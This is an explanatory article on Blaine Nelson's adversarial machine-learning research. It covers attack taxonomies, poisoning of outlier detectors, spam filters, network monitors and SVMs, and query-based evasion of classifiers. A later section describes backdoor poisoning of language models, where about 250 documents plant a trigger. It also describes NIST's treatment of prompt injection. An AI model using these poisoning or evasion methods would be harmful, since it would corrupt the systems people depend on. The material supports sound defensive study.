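# Blaine Nelson on the security of machine learning, from poisoning attacks to automated jailbreaks

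## Nelson's career and the classification of attacks on learning systems

Blaine Nelson is a computer scientist who studies how attackers can make machine learning systems fail and what the systems' builders can do about it. This field is now called adversarial machine learning. He started in the mid-2000s as a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, where he and his colleagues worked mainly on spam filters and detectors of viruses and network intrusions. He has since moved on to language models.

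Nelson earned a bachelor's degree at the University of South Carolina in 2003, then a master's (2005) and a doctorate (2010) at Berkeley. He held two postdoctoral posts in Germany, at Tübingen from 2011 to 2013 and at Potsdam until 2014. He spent the next seven years at Google, first in its fraud-detection group and from 2016 in the team that counters abuse of its services. In April 2021 he joined Robust Intelligence, a start-up that sold tests and protections for machine-learning models. Cisco later bought the company, and Nelson became an engineering architect at Cisco.

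Cisco's staff biography credits Blaine Nelson with having "co-established the foundations" of the field. That credit is shared, since nearly all his papers have several authors and the group had predecessors. In the keynote *Wild Patterns*, Biggio (2025), one of Nelson's later co-authors, dates the preliminary work to 2004–2006.

### A detector that was easy to break

Nelson's research on the security of machine learning began with a project in his second year at Berkeley that used basic statistics about email to spot messages carrying viruses. In Robust Intelligence's *Blaine Nelson* (2021), an interview on the company's website, he called the project "very naive" and said it was clear that "you could break the thing pretty easily". He was also taking a class on computer security and machine learning, where a classmate proposed a framework for working out how secure a learning algorithm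 is. Nelson wrote a paper on the framework with Marco Barreno, Russell Sears, Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar. The virus detector became his master's thesis, which also supplied the mathematics for the paper's one worked attack, on a simple outlier detector.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) listed earlier results on attacks against learning systems. Michael Kearns and Ming Li had proved in 1993 that a learner cannot in general keep its error rate below ε once an attacker controls a fraction ε/(1+ε) of the training data. For a 10% error rate, that is about 9% of the data. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming had described how to find words that would get spam past a filter by training a second filter on the first one's responses. These findings concerned separate systems, and nobody had a common scheme for comparing them.

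### The assumption under attack

A learner, in this literature, is the algorithm that turns training data into a model. Given examples x₁, x₂ and so on with correct labels y₁, y₂ and so on, it picks from some family of functions the one with the smallest total loss, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong each prediction is:

f* = argmin Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This sum counts errors on old data, while the user cares about errors on new data. Using one to predict the other assumes stationarity, meaning that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. This assumption is weak for a spam filter, because spammers write part of the data and profit when the training data is a bad guide to future messages. They can violate the assumption by tampering with the messages the filter trains on or by changing the messages they send afterwards. Four years later, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues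 (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, called dealing with violations of stationarity "the crux of the secure learning problem".

Retraining does not remove the difficulty. An online learner, which updates as data arrive, copes better with benign changes in the data. But because its prediction function is designed to change, an attacker has continual opportunities to steer it, and gradual manipulation may be hard to notice.

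### Three axes

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks by their influence, the security violation they cause, and their specificity. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter the training data (most researchers now call this poisoning), from exploratory attacks, which probe or exploit the finished model without altering training. The main exploratory attack is evasion, in which the attacker changes an input so that the model misjudges it. The security violation is either to integrity, where harmful items get through as false negatives, or to availability, where the attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Specificity is a continuous scale from targeted attacks on one or a few items to indiscriminate attacks that succeed with any item in a broad class.

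Treating each axis as a two-way choice gives eight cells. The 2010 paper filled them with attacks on a spam filter:

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Train the filter to pass one planned spam | Train it to pass any one of many variants |
| Causative, availability | Train it to block one particular message | Train it to block much of the legitimate mail |
| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam | Try many spams and use whichever gets through |
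| Exploratory, availability | Flood one person's inbox with stray replies | Flood any of several inboxes |

Suppose the spammer sells watches and plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Some weeks earlier, he sends a harmless-looking note: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both use the same nine words, so a filter that looks only at which words occur cannot tell them apart. If the filter trains on the note as legitimate mail, it will later let the pitch through. This is a causative integrity attack, which depends on the filter retraining before the campaign starts and works less well for words such as "Viagra" that already strongly indicate spam.

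The same spammer could attack availability. He fills obvious spam with ordinary words, the filter learns to associate those words with spam, and it starts blocking legitimate mail. A user who loses enough mail switches the filter off and then sees the advertisements. A dishonest merchant might instead choose words that make the filter block a particular order sent to a rival. Nelson and colleagues later built both kinds of attack against SpamBayes, a widely used filter.

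A spammer who cannot influence training can still reword the message with rarer synonyms or alter its headers. He needs some way to check whether the changes worked, and he can disguise the advertisement only so much before it sells less.

The last row of the table has the weakest example. The spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge spam run, and the victim is flooded with bounce messages, holiday replies and complaints. None of that mail is spam, so the filter makes no error by delivering it. Barreno and colleagues conceded that exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself were uncommon, and suspected that an attacker who cannot influence training has easier ways to deny service. They did suggest a better-fitting attack, in which the attacker sends many emails with images so that the filter's slow image analysis delays other mail.

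### Defences, and their price

The 2006 paper proposed regularisation as a defence against causative attacks. This standard statistical technique adds a penalty for complexity, so the learner minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f), where J(f) might be the sum of the squares of the model's parameters and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty favours smoother functions, which have fewer irregularities for an attacker to exploit. It can also encode experts' prior knowledge of the problem, so that the data, including planted data, have less influence on the result.

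The authors suggested randomisation as a defence against targeted attacks. An attacker who wants one particular item misjudged has to push the decision boundary (the border between what the model accepts and what it rejects) just past that item. This takes more work if the boundary's exact position is partly random and the attacker gets imperfect feedback.

They proposed hiding information from the attacker as a defense against exploratory attacks, but did not expect too much from it. Following normal security practice, they assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and so might be able to work out the model's state from a few well-chosen probes. They also doubted that keeping the training set secret would help much, since attackers usually know something about the domain.

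The remaining idea was to detect attacks. After training, the defender can test the model on known intrusions and close variants of them. An unusually high number of misses suggests that the training data was poisoned. A sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary suggests that someone is probing the model. The defender could also let an attacker believe that the model had never seen a certain intrusion, and then watch for anyone who tries it.

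Barreno and colleagues called all this "speculative work" and left future research to determine its practical value. The description was accurate, since the paper reports no experiments on these defences.

The trade-off they described has lasted better. A learner that relies heavily on prior knowledge adapts poorly to new data, while one that relies more on the data is easier to mislead. If ten messages are enough to teach a filter about a new kind of spam, ten forged messages can teach it something false. Raising λ in the formula reduces the influence of poisoned messages, but also that of honest ones. Randomisation has a drawback too, because it raises the error rate on ordinary inputs.

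The 2010 paper argued more generally that changes that protect a learner against the worst case usually make it less effective on average. Its example was a classifier that Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues had built to anticipate an attacker's best disguise. When nobody disguises anything, that classifier gets some cases wrong that the plain version gets right.

### From a list of attacks to a game

*Open problems in the security of learning* (Barreno, Bartlett et al., 2008), which Nelson wrote with seven co-authors, set out a three-part research agenda: to prove bounds on how far an attacker can influence a learner, to determine which kinds of information and access help an attacker most, and to develop learning techniques that withstand attack.

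The 2010 paper supplied a formal structure for that agenda. It also narrowed the definition of availability attacks, which in 2006 had covered errors of both kinds, to denial of service "usually via false positives". More importantly, it turned the classification into a game between attacker and defender. In the exploratory version:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure for producing the inputs that the model will face.
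3. H trains on data the attacker has not touched and yields a classifier f. The attacker's procedure then generates new inputs, possibly with full knowledge of f and of the training data, and the two sides add up the cost of f's mistakes.

In the causative version, the attacker also chooses a procedure that shapes the training data. The influence axis determines which moves are allowed, and the other two axes determine the costs. The defender's costs are high for false negatives in an integrity attack and for a handful of items in a targeted attack. The order of play puts the defender at a disadvantage, because the defender must commit to H first and then face an attacker who knows it. Dalvi's defence had assumed the reverse order, with the defender responding to the attacker.

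In a repeated game, the defender can also keep a panel of classifiers ("experts") with different security properties and weight their advice by past performance. For some versions of this game, mathematicians had already found weighting rules that shrink the average gap between the combined learner and the best single expert towards zero over many rounds, even if the attacker controls the data. An attack then has to beat the whole panel. However, the guarantee is only relative to the best expert, so it offers little protection if every expert fails against an attack.

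In his doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson argued that attacks can "transform the learner into a liability" for the system it is meant to protect, and that a designer who analyses the threats beforehand can choose learning techniques that limit the damage.

### Privacy as a third violation

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), a survey by Huang, Joseph and colleagues that Nelson again co-authored, added privacy to the earlier scheme as a third kind of security violation, alongside integrity and availability. An attacker may want to learn from a model's answers what was in its training data, which might be medical records or private mail, rather than cause a misclassification. In the survey's classification, both causative and exploratory attacks can violate privacy.

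For this violation, unlike the other two, they had a defence with a proof. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork had introduced, applies to any randomised procedure M that releases information about a database. Take two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one row. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible output t,

log [ Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t) ] ≤ ε

With ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make any given output at most about 10.5% more likely. The usual way to provide this protection is to add random noise to the answer. Huang and colleagues described adding noise to the weights that define the boundary of a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can. If ε is small enough and the number of queries stays well below the number of rows, the protection holds with high probability even against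 an attacker who knows or wrote every row but one. The noise reduces accuracy, and the group proved limits on how much privacy and accuracy an SVM can have together.

Randomisation thus had a firm use, though a different one from that in 2006. In the survey, Nelson and his co-authors admitted that they had expected randomisation to help against integrity and availability attacks as well, but that "few positive results are known". They also knew of no proven defence against evasion.

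### Dagstuhl, 2012, and the book

In September 2012 Nelson coordinated a five-day workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings, which Joseph, Tygar, Pavel Laskov and Fabio Roli organised. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, participants repeatedly raised the concern that security practitioners were uneasy about machine learning and reluctant to use it. They wanted methods that people could inspect and interpret, with human operators guiding the learning and checking its results. They also called for a proper definition of a learner's security and benchmarks to measure it. The workshop's manifesto (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013, in *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*) emphasised new formal methods with provable guarantees and identified applications outside computer security where the same problems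 might arise, including computer vision and social-media spam.

Ten years later, another Dagstuhl seminar still had the question "Can machine learning be secure in all settings?" on its agenda. Its report, *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, 2022), describes most proposed defences as heuristics without formal guarantees.

Joseph, Nelson, Benjamin Rubinstein and Tygar collected the Berkeley work in a book, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2019. Its third chapter, *A Framework for Secure Learning* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), keeps the three properties and the game. It also classifies attacks by the phase of learning they target, starting with measurement. An attacker who knows how a system measures its inputs can craft malicious inputs whose measurements look innocent, and the owner may then need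 to redesign the instruments. The chapter still describes work on defences as "more tentative" than work on attacks.

### What the NIST taxonomy kept and added

The closest thing to an official vocabulary is in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), report AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition dates from March 2025. Nelson is not one of its six authors, although two of them worked at Cisco. The report keeps much of the Berkeley scheme under other names. It divides attacks into those at training time and those at deployment time, which is essentially the influence axis, and classifies the attacker's objectives as availability, integrity and privacy. Specificity is no longer a general axis, only a label on certain attacks, such as targeted poisoning.

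The definition of an integrity attack has widened since 2006, when it meant getting a system to classify an intrusion as normal traffic. In the NIST report, it covers causing any prediction that serves the attacker's purpose. The broader definition suits cases such as an image classifier mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, where neither class is "harmful". The exploratory availability category, which had few examples, now has a substantial one in energy-latency attacks, which require only the ability to send inputs to a neural network. The slow image analysis described in the 2010 paper was an early version of this idea.

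For conventional classifiers, the report adds two dimensions. The first is what the attacker controls, which may be training data, labels, model parameters, source code, test inputs, or only query access. The second is what the attacker knows, from everything (white-box) to almost nothing (black-box). The Berkeley papers had discussed both at length but had not made them part of the classification. On privacy, Vassilev and colleagues report that values of ε used in practice can be far from small. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which allows a ratio of more than 300 million in the formula above. Designers accept such values because the worst-case analysis is often loose and a stricter setting would reduce accuracy too much.

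Generative models, which produce text or images instead of sorting inputs into classes, required a larger change. The NIST index lists prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions that should govern a model, under availability, integrity and privacy, so a defender can no longer tell from the technique alone which of the three is at risk. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else.

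The report also adds a fourth objective, misuse, for attacks that get around a developer's restrictions on a model's output. The older categories fit these attacks badly. A spam filter protects a victim from an attacker, and it fails when it misclassifies a message. When someone gets a language model to give forbidden instructions, the attacker is the model's own user, and the output may be exactly what they asked for.

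## Poisoning: corrupting the data a system learns from

When Nelson and his colleagues built their virus detector at Berkeley, they did not consider that an attacker might write some of its training data. In his thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, he called this an oversight and said it had led to his first project on adversarial learning. Between 2005 and 2012 he and his co-authors poisoned four learners, each harder to analyse than the last, and tried to work out how much bad data an attacker needs. Their answers ranged from 19 times the amount of clean data to one point added to a hundred.

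### Dragging a detector towards a target

The simplest of the four is the outlier detector that Barreno and colleagues analysed in 2006. It draws a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its training data (a hypersphere, when the data have many dimensions) and flags anything outside. When it retrains, it adds only the new points it accepted as normal, and it never discards old ones.

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a point G that lies well outside the sphere. If he submits G itself, the detector rejects it and does not train on it. His best move is to submit points where the line from the centre to G meets the edge of the sphere. The detector accepts them, its mean shifts towards G, and he repeats the process from the new edge.

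Each step gets harder. If the detector already holds n points, one more at the edge moves the centre by 1/(n+1) of a radius. Starting from N clean points and adding M of his own, the attacker moves it by 1/(N+1) + … + 1/(N+M) radii, which is at most ln((N+M)/N). To move it D radii he therefore needs

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 clean points, a shift of one radius takes about 1,700 attack points and a shift of three radii about 19,000. These figures assume the detector retrains after every attack point. If it retrains only ten times during the attack, a shift of three radii takes about 34,000 attack points.

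This result favored the defender, even though the analysis assumed that the attacker knows the detector's exact state and controls all the new data. But it depends on the detector keeping all its old data, and Nelson acknowledged in the thesis that such a detector also responds less and less to legitimate changes in the data.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that keeps only a fixed number of points, n. In the simplest version, each new point replaces the weight of one average point, so every attack point moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, however long the attack has been running. Moving the centre three radii then takes 3,000 points instead of 19,000, and the number needed grows in proportion to the distance instead of exponentially. Kloft and Laskov showed that limiting the attacker restores some security. If he controls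 at most a fixed fraction of the traffic, or if the operator tolerates only so many false alarms, he can never move the centre beyond a certain distance. Their tests on real web traffic agreed closely with these bounds, so the attacker's share of the data is a sensible thing to measure for this learner.

### Teaching a spam filter to block real mail

The spam filter SpamBayes was a more realistic target. People had downloaded it more than 700,000 times, and it relied on machine learning alone, without handwritten rules. In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed how to make it useless.

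The filter scores each word by how often it has turned up in spam and in legitimate mail. Let s be the fraction of the spam in the training set that contains the word w, and h the fraction of the legitimate mail that does. The raw score is

P(w) = s / (s + h)

SpamBayes then pulls the score towards a neutral 0.5, strongly for words that are rare in its training data and very little for common ones. To judge a message, it combines the scores of up to 150 words, choosing those furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It then uses the combined score to classify the message as legitimate, spam or "unsure".

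The group gave the name "dictionary attack" to the trick of stuffing spam with ordinary words. The user marks the emails as spam, quite correctly, and the score of every word in them goes up. Checking labels by hand is no protection, because the labels are right. For a filter trained on 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spams, the formula gives these scores:

| Where the word had appeared | Score before | Score after 101 attack emails |
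|---|---|---|
| 100 legitimate emails, 5 spams | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 10 legitimate emails, no spam | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Nowhere | 0.50 | above 0.99 |

The first word used to be good evidence that a message was legitimate, but the filter now ignores it. The other two, perhaps a client's surname and the name of a new product, are now strong evidence of spam.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of real email, using the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. When they added 101 attack emails to 10,000 ordinary ones, so that attack emails made up about 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Using words from an English dictionary did less damage because a dictionary lacks the slang and misspellings that people use.

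The group pointed out that the 1% figure understates how much text the attacker added, because each attack email was enormous. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set, so the attacker had written roughly 86% of the text. A filter could refuse to train on very long emails, but the attacker could then split the dictionary among a larger number of shorter ones.

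An attacker who wants to block one particular email needs far fewer words. In the focused attack, he guesses some of the words the email will contain, such as the names of a rival bidder and its products, and sends spam containing them. The group tried this on 20 target emails, adding 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently. A later version of the experiment, reported in the thesis, used longer targets and a 10,000-message inbox. In that version, 101 attack emails containing half the target's words kept the target from being classified as legitimate more than 90% of the time.

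The thesis also covers an integrity attack. The attacker sends harmless text with the same kind of headers that his later spam will carry, hoping that the user files it as legitimate. When that works, a few hundred of these messages make the filter misclassify more than 80% of the later spam, up from about 10%. Nelson thought this attack less plausible than the other two because it requires a careless user.

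#### Two defences

The group's main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each suspect email before the filter trains on it:

1. Draw a small training set of 20 messages and a separate test set of 50.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the suspect.
3. Compare their errors on the test set, repeat with five random draws, and discard the suspect if it does too much harm on average.

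One email has far more weight in a training set of 21 than in one of 10,000, so its effect is easier to see. In a small trial, each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spams reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those figures catches every attack email in the trial without rejecting any of the ordinary spam.

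RONI failed against the focused attack because a focused email is aimed at a single future message, which is not in the test set. In the larger trial in the thesis, RONI again removed every dictionary email, but it caught only 7% of focused emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words and 25% when he knew them all. It also threw out about 3% of ordinary mail. The filter trained on the remaining mail classified 95% of legitimate mail correctly instead of 98%, though it did better on spam. Nelson also noted that RONI has to train several filters for every message it checks, and that it may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the filter needs to learn from.

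The second defence, a dynamic threshold, keeps the poisoned emails in the training data and moves the cut-offs between the three classes. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even when the old cut-offs no longer fit. The filter trains on half its data and uses the other half to choose new cut-offs. In a preliminary test, no legitimate mail was classified as spam, but almost all the spam was classified as "unsure", even at 1% poisoning, and a user would still have had to sort it by hand.

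Nelson suspected that such attacks were already happening. His colleagues had received emails that consisted of long strings of rare words and advertised nothing, though too few to poison a large commercial filter.

### Hiding a flood from a network monitor

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which a set of measurements varies most. In 2004, Anukool Lakhina and colleagues used it to monitor an internet backbone for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned this kind of monitor and then designed one that was harder to poison. Nelson's thesis gives the results in detail.

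The test data came from Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes, which gives 144 possible routes from an entry point to an exit point. Operators can easily measure the traffic on each link but not on each route. Four directions accounted for most of the variation in link traffic, and the monitor treats variation along them as normal. It subtracts that part from each new measurement and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

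An attacker who plans to flood one route spends the week before sending uneven amounts of junk traffic, or chaff, along it. Traffic on that route now varies more, so PCA turns one of its "normal" directions towards the route. When the flood comes, much of it lies along that direction, and the part outside the normal directions stays small.

Before poisoning, the monitor missed 3.67% of simulated floods. One attacker could see only the link where his traffic entered, and he added chaff whenever that link was already busy. By increasing average traffic on the affected links by 10%, he raised the miss rate to 28%. An attacker who knew the entire network, including its future traffic, could raise it to 38%. No real attacker has that knowledge, but the comparison shows that seeing only one link was a small handicap. At 20% chaff, the monitor did barely better than guessing.

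A patient attacker can do the same with smaller steps. The monitor retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever it flagged, and a slightly poisoned monitor flags less. When chaff raised traffic by 5% a week, the miss rate reached 50% after three weeks, whereas reaching 50% in a single week took an increase of about 18%. The group called this the "boiling frog" attack and ran it on simulated traffic, because real traffic changed so much from week to week that PCA often performed poorly even without an attacker.

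ANTIDOTE, the replacement, changes how the monitor measures variation. Ordinary PCA uses variance, which squares each deviation from the mean and so lets a few extreme values dominate. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, it is 1, and it stays 1 if the 100 becomes 1,000. An attacker has to control half the data to move this measure to any value they choose. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold from medians.

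Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as PCA, and with about 5% chaff or more it performed better. Against the attacker who saw one link, it missed about half as many floods as PCA. Under slow poisoning at 2% a week, it missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while PCA missed more than half. Faster poisoning eventually failed because ANTIDOTE detected more of the chaff as the amount grew and excluded it from training.

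However, the group had designed its strongest attack to defeat PCA. Against ANTIDOTE, that attack was the weakest of the three, less harmful even than chaff sent at random. Nobody had yet looked for the best attack on ANTIDOTE, and the thesis lists this as an open question.

### One mislabelled digit

The attacks on the first three learners were fairly obvious: push the mean, fill the email with words, or add variance. An SVM has no such obvious attack, because its boundary depends on a subset of the training points, and that subset can change whenever a point is added. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used calculus to find one.

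The attacker adds one point x_c with a wrong label and looks for the position where it does the most damage. He measures damage on a validation set, a separate sample of correctly labelled points (x_k, y_k) with each y_k either +1 or −1:

maximise over x_c:  L(x_c) = Σ_k max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k))

Here f is the SVM trained on the clean data plus x_c. A validation point adds nothing to the sum if it lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and it adds more the further it lies on the wrong side.

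The difficulty is that f changes whenever x_c moves, and retraining for every possible position would take far too long. The optimality conditions of the SVM provide a short cut. Training gives each point i a weight α_i between 0 and a maximum C. Points well clear of the boundary get weight 0 and have no influence, and points that are misclassified or too close get C. Points exactly on the margin get something in between, and for each of them the trained SVM must satisfy

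Σ_j Q_ij α_j + y_i b − 1 = 0, together with Σ_j y_j α_j = 0

where Q_ij is the similarity of points i and j, with a minus sign if their labels differ, and b is the offset of the boundary. Now move x_c by a tiny amount. As long as no point passes from one group to another, these equations must go on holding, so the weights and the offset have to change in just the way that keeps them true. Working out that change means solving a set of linear equations. It tells the attacker how the boundary will respond, and therefore which direction increases L fastest.

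The attack starts from a copy of a real point with its label flipped. It moves the point a small step in the direction that most increases the SVM's error, updates the SVM, and repeats until the gain is negligible. It may stop at a local peak instead of the most damaging point. The attack also works for SVMs with curved boundaries, and it produces an actual input, which earlier attacks on such models could not do. The group later also used gradients to evade trained SVMs.

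Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on SVMs trained to distinguish handwritten 7s from 1s, 9s from 8s, and 4s from 0s, using 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the example runs, a single poison image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping a label at random raised it much less, so most of the damage came from altering the image. The attack straightened the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1 until the digit began to look like a 1.

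These figures come with large reservations. The attacker knew the whole training set, which the group called generally unrealistic, although a substitute sample from the same source might be enough. The training set was also so small that a single point could have a large effect. Averaged over many random samples, the error still rose steadily as the group added poison points, but it varied widely from run to run. The paper's lasting contribution was its method, which treats poisoning as an optimisation problem that accounts for how a poison point changes the trained model. The paper won the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time award in 2022.

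In *Understanding the Risk Factors of Learning in Adversarial Environments* (2011), a year before the SVM paper, Nelson, Biggio and Laskov built adversarial corruption into the formal account of learning and derived a criterion for a classifier's robustness to it.

### Poisoning language models

Developers train language models on text from all over the web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can easily add documents but could hardly write 1% of the total. That limit isn't reassuring, because whether poisoning works doesn't depend on the attacker's share of the data.

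In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Their trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The share of the training data that the attacker had to poison fell by the same factor. A limit on poisoned data stated as a percentage therefore becomes looser as the training set grows.

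The SpamBayes formula gives some idea of why this can happen. If a word appears in no honest email, its score after n attack emails is (0.5 + n)/(1 + n). Ten attack emails raise the score to 0.95, whether the inbox holds a thousand messages or a million, because no honest message lowers it. A rare trigger phrase may be in a similar position, but this is only an analogy, since a language model is a far more complicated learner.

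Clarke and colleagues studied fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset, in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026). They found that, in small models, poisoned fine-tuning data with little effect alone can create a hidden backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting data. Because mixing lowers the poisoned share, a rule that rejects datasets above a certain share could reject the harmless version and accept the dangerous one.

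## Evasion: changing inputs to get past a trained classifier

Many attackers cannot influence the training data and have to get past a classifier that is already trained. Every change to an item makes it less useful to them, so they want the least damaging change that works. Between 2010 and 2014, Nelson and his co-authors first worked out how many test messages an attacker would have to send, and later built attacks that follow the slope of the classifier's score.

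### Lowd and Meek's version of the problem

When Dalvi and colleagues studied disguised spam in 2004, they assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave the attacker black-box access instead: he can submit any item and see whether the classifier flags it. He starts with one item that it flags and one that it accepts. He also has a cost function, which measures how far an item x is from the item xᴬ that he would most like to send:

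a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|

Here aᵢ is the amount that changing feature i by one unit adds to the cost. The attacker wants an accepted item whose cost is as low as possible, or close to it.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and flags the item if the total exceeds a threshold. Each change to a feature carries a penalty for the attacker. If features can take any value, the attacker can minimize the penalty by changing only the feature that lowers the total most per unit of penalty. Suppose the total has to fall by 12. Changing feature A by one unit lowers it by 4 with a penalty of 2, while changing feature B by one unit lowers it by 3 with a penalty of 1. The penalty is 6 using A alone, 4 using B alone, and between 4 and 6 using both. Lowd and Meek's attacker finds the best feature by estimating all the weights, which amounts to reconstructing the decision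 boundary.

Word filters are harder to attack because a word is either in the message or not. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. But the attacker doesn't need to know which words matter. He starts with a message the filter accepts and brings it closer to the one he wants to send, undoing changes or replacing two changes with one as long as the filter still accepts the result. If all changes count equally, he ends up with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

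They tried this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the attacker needed a median of 34 word changes to get past one filter and 12 to get past the other. More than half of his messages used at most 17% more changes than the minimum. The search took a median of about 25,000 queries against the first filter and 10,000 against the second, which a mail provider might well notice. The medians exclude the 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other in which he never found a first word that affected the filter's decision.

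### Evasion without reconstructing the boundary

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010; journal version 2012) extended the problem to a much larger family of classifiers. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. A classifier is "convex-inducing" if either the items it flags or the items it accepts form a convex set. For a linear classifier, both sets are convex. The spherical outlier detector from Nelson's first paper is also convex-inducing, because the region it accepts is a ball.

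The items that cost at most C form a diamond-shaped body around xᴬ. With D features, it has 2D corners, each reached by raising or lowering a single feature as far as C allows. When the flagged items form the convex set, the attacker queries these corners. If the classifier flags all of them, convexity guarantees that it flags every item in the body, so any evasion must cost more than C. If one corner isn't flagged, the attacker has an evasion that costs C and can look for one that costs less.

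This allows a binary search on the cost. Suppose the attacker knows that the minimum lies between 1 and 100 and wants to be within 10% of it. He always tries the geometric mean of his two bounds, which is the square root of their product. If the true minimum is 6, the search goes like this:

| Round | Cost tried | Result | Minimum lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | A corner gets through | 1 and 10 |
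| 2 | 3.16 | All flagged | 3.16 and 10 |
| 3 | 5.62 | All flagged | 5.62 and 10 |
| 4 | 7.50 | A corner gets through | 5.62 and 7.50 |
| 5 | 6.49 | A corner gets through | 5.62 and 6.49 |
| 6 | 6.04 | A corner gets through | 5.62 and 6.04 |

The bounds are now within 7.5% of each other. In general, if the initial bounds differ by a factor G and the attacker will accept a cost up to 1+ε times the minimum, the number of rounds is

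L = log₂ [ log G / log(1+ε) ], rounded up

Six rounds of search in a single direction would take six queries. With D features, each round can take up to 2D queries, so six rounds with 100 features take at most 1,200. This maximum doubles when the number of features doubles, whereas the number of queries in an exhaustive search would grow exponentially. The attacker can also save queries by dropping any direction in which the classifier still flags him after a change of the same size has got through in another direction. In a refined version of the search, the number of queries grows as L + √L·D, where L is the number of rounds. No method can do much better, because every method needs at least D queries in the worst case.

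The search is much slower when the accepted items form the convex set, as they do for the spherical detector. The accepted point closest to xᴬ may then lie on a face of the diamond, where checking only the corners would miss it. The group's method takes random walks through the accepted region and repeatedly cuts away the part further from xᴬ. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, which is polynomial, but for 100 features D⁵ is ten billion, so this half of the result is only of theoretical interest.

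The paper's main conclusion is that an attacker can find a near-optimal evasion without reconstructing the decision boundary. Reconstructing a general convex boundary can take exponentially many queries, but the attacker needs only one near-optimal point that the classifier labels benign.

The result depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. It holds for both kinds of convex-inducing classifier when he adds up the changes to each feature, as in the formula above. For straight-line distance and a convex flagged set, Nelson and colleagues proved that no efficient method exists for any fixed level of accuracy. The changes within a given distance then form a round ball, and testing the points where it meets the axes tells the attacker little about the rest of it. Their lower bound for 100 features and 10% accuracy works out at about 10³⁷ queries. This gives defenders only limited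 reassurance, because the bound concerns the hardest classifier in the family and an attacker who insists on coming within 10% of the minimum change, while a spammer may accept a change twice as large as the minimum.

### What the model left out

*Classifier Evasion*, a 2011 position paper by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, lists ten open questions about this model. One concerns its assumption that the attacker can query any combination of features. A real spammer has to send emails, and some combinations don't correspond to any email. The model also assumes that the classifier stays fixed, gives the same answer every time and reveals only yes or no. If a linear classifier also revealed its score, D+1 queries would be enough to reconstruct it completely.

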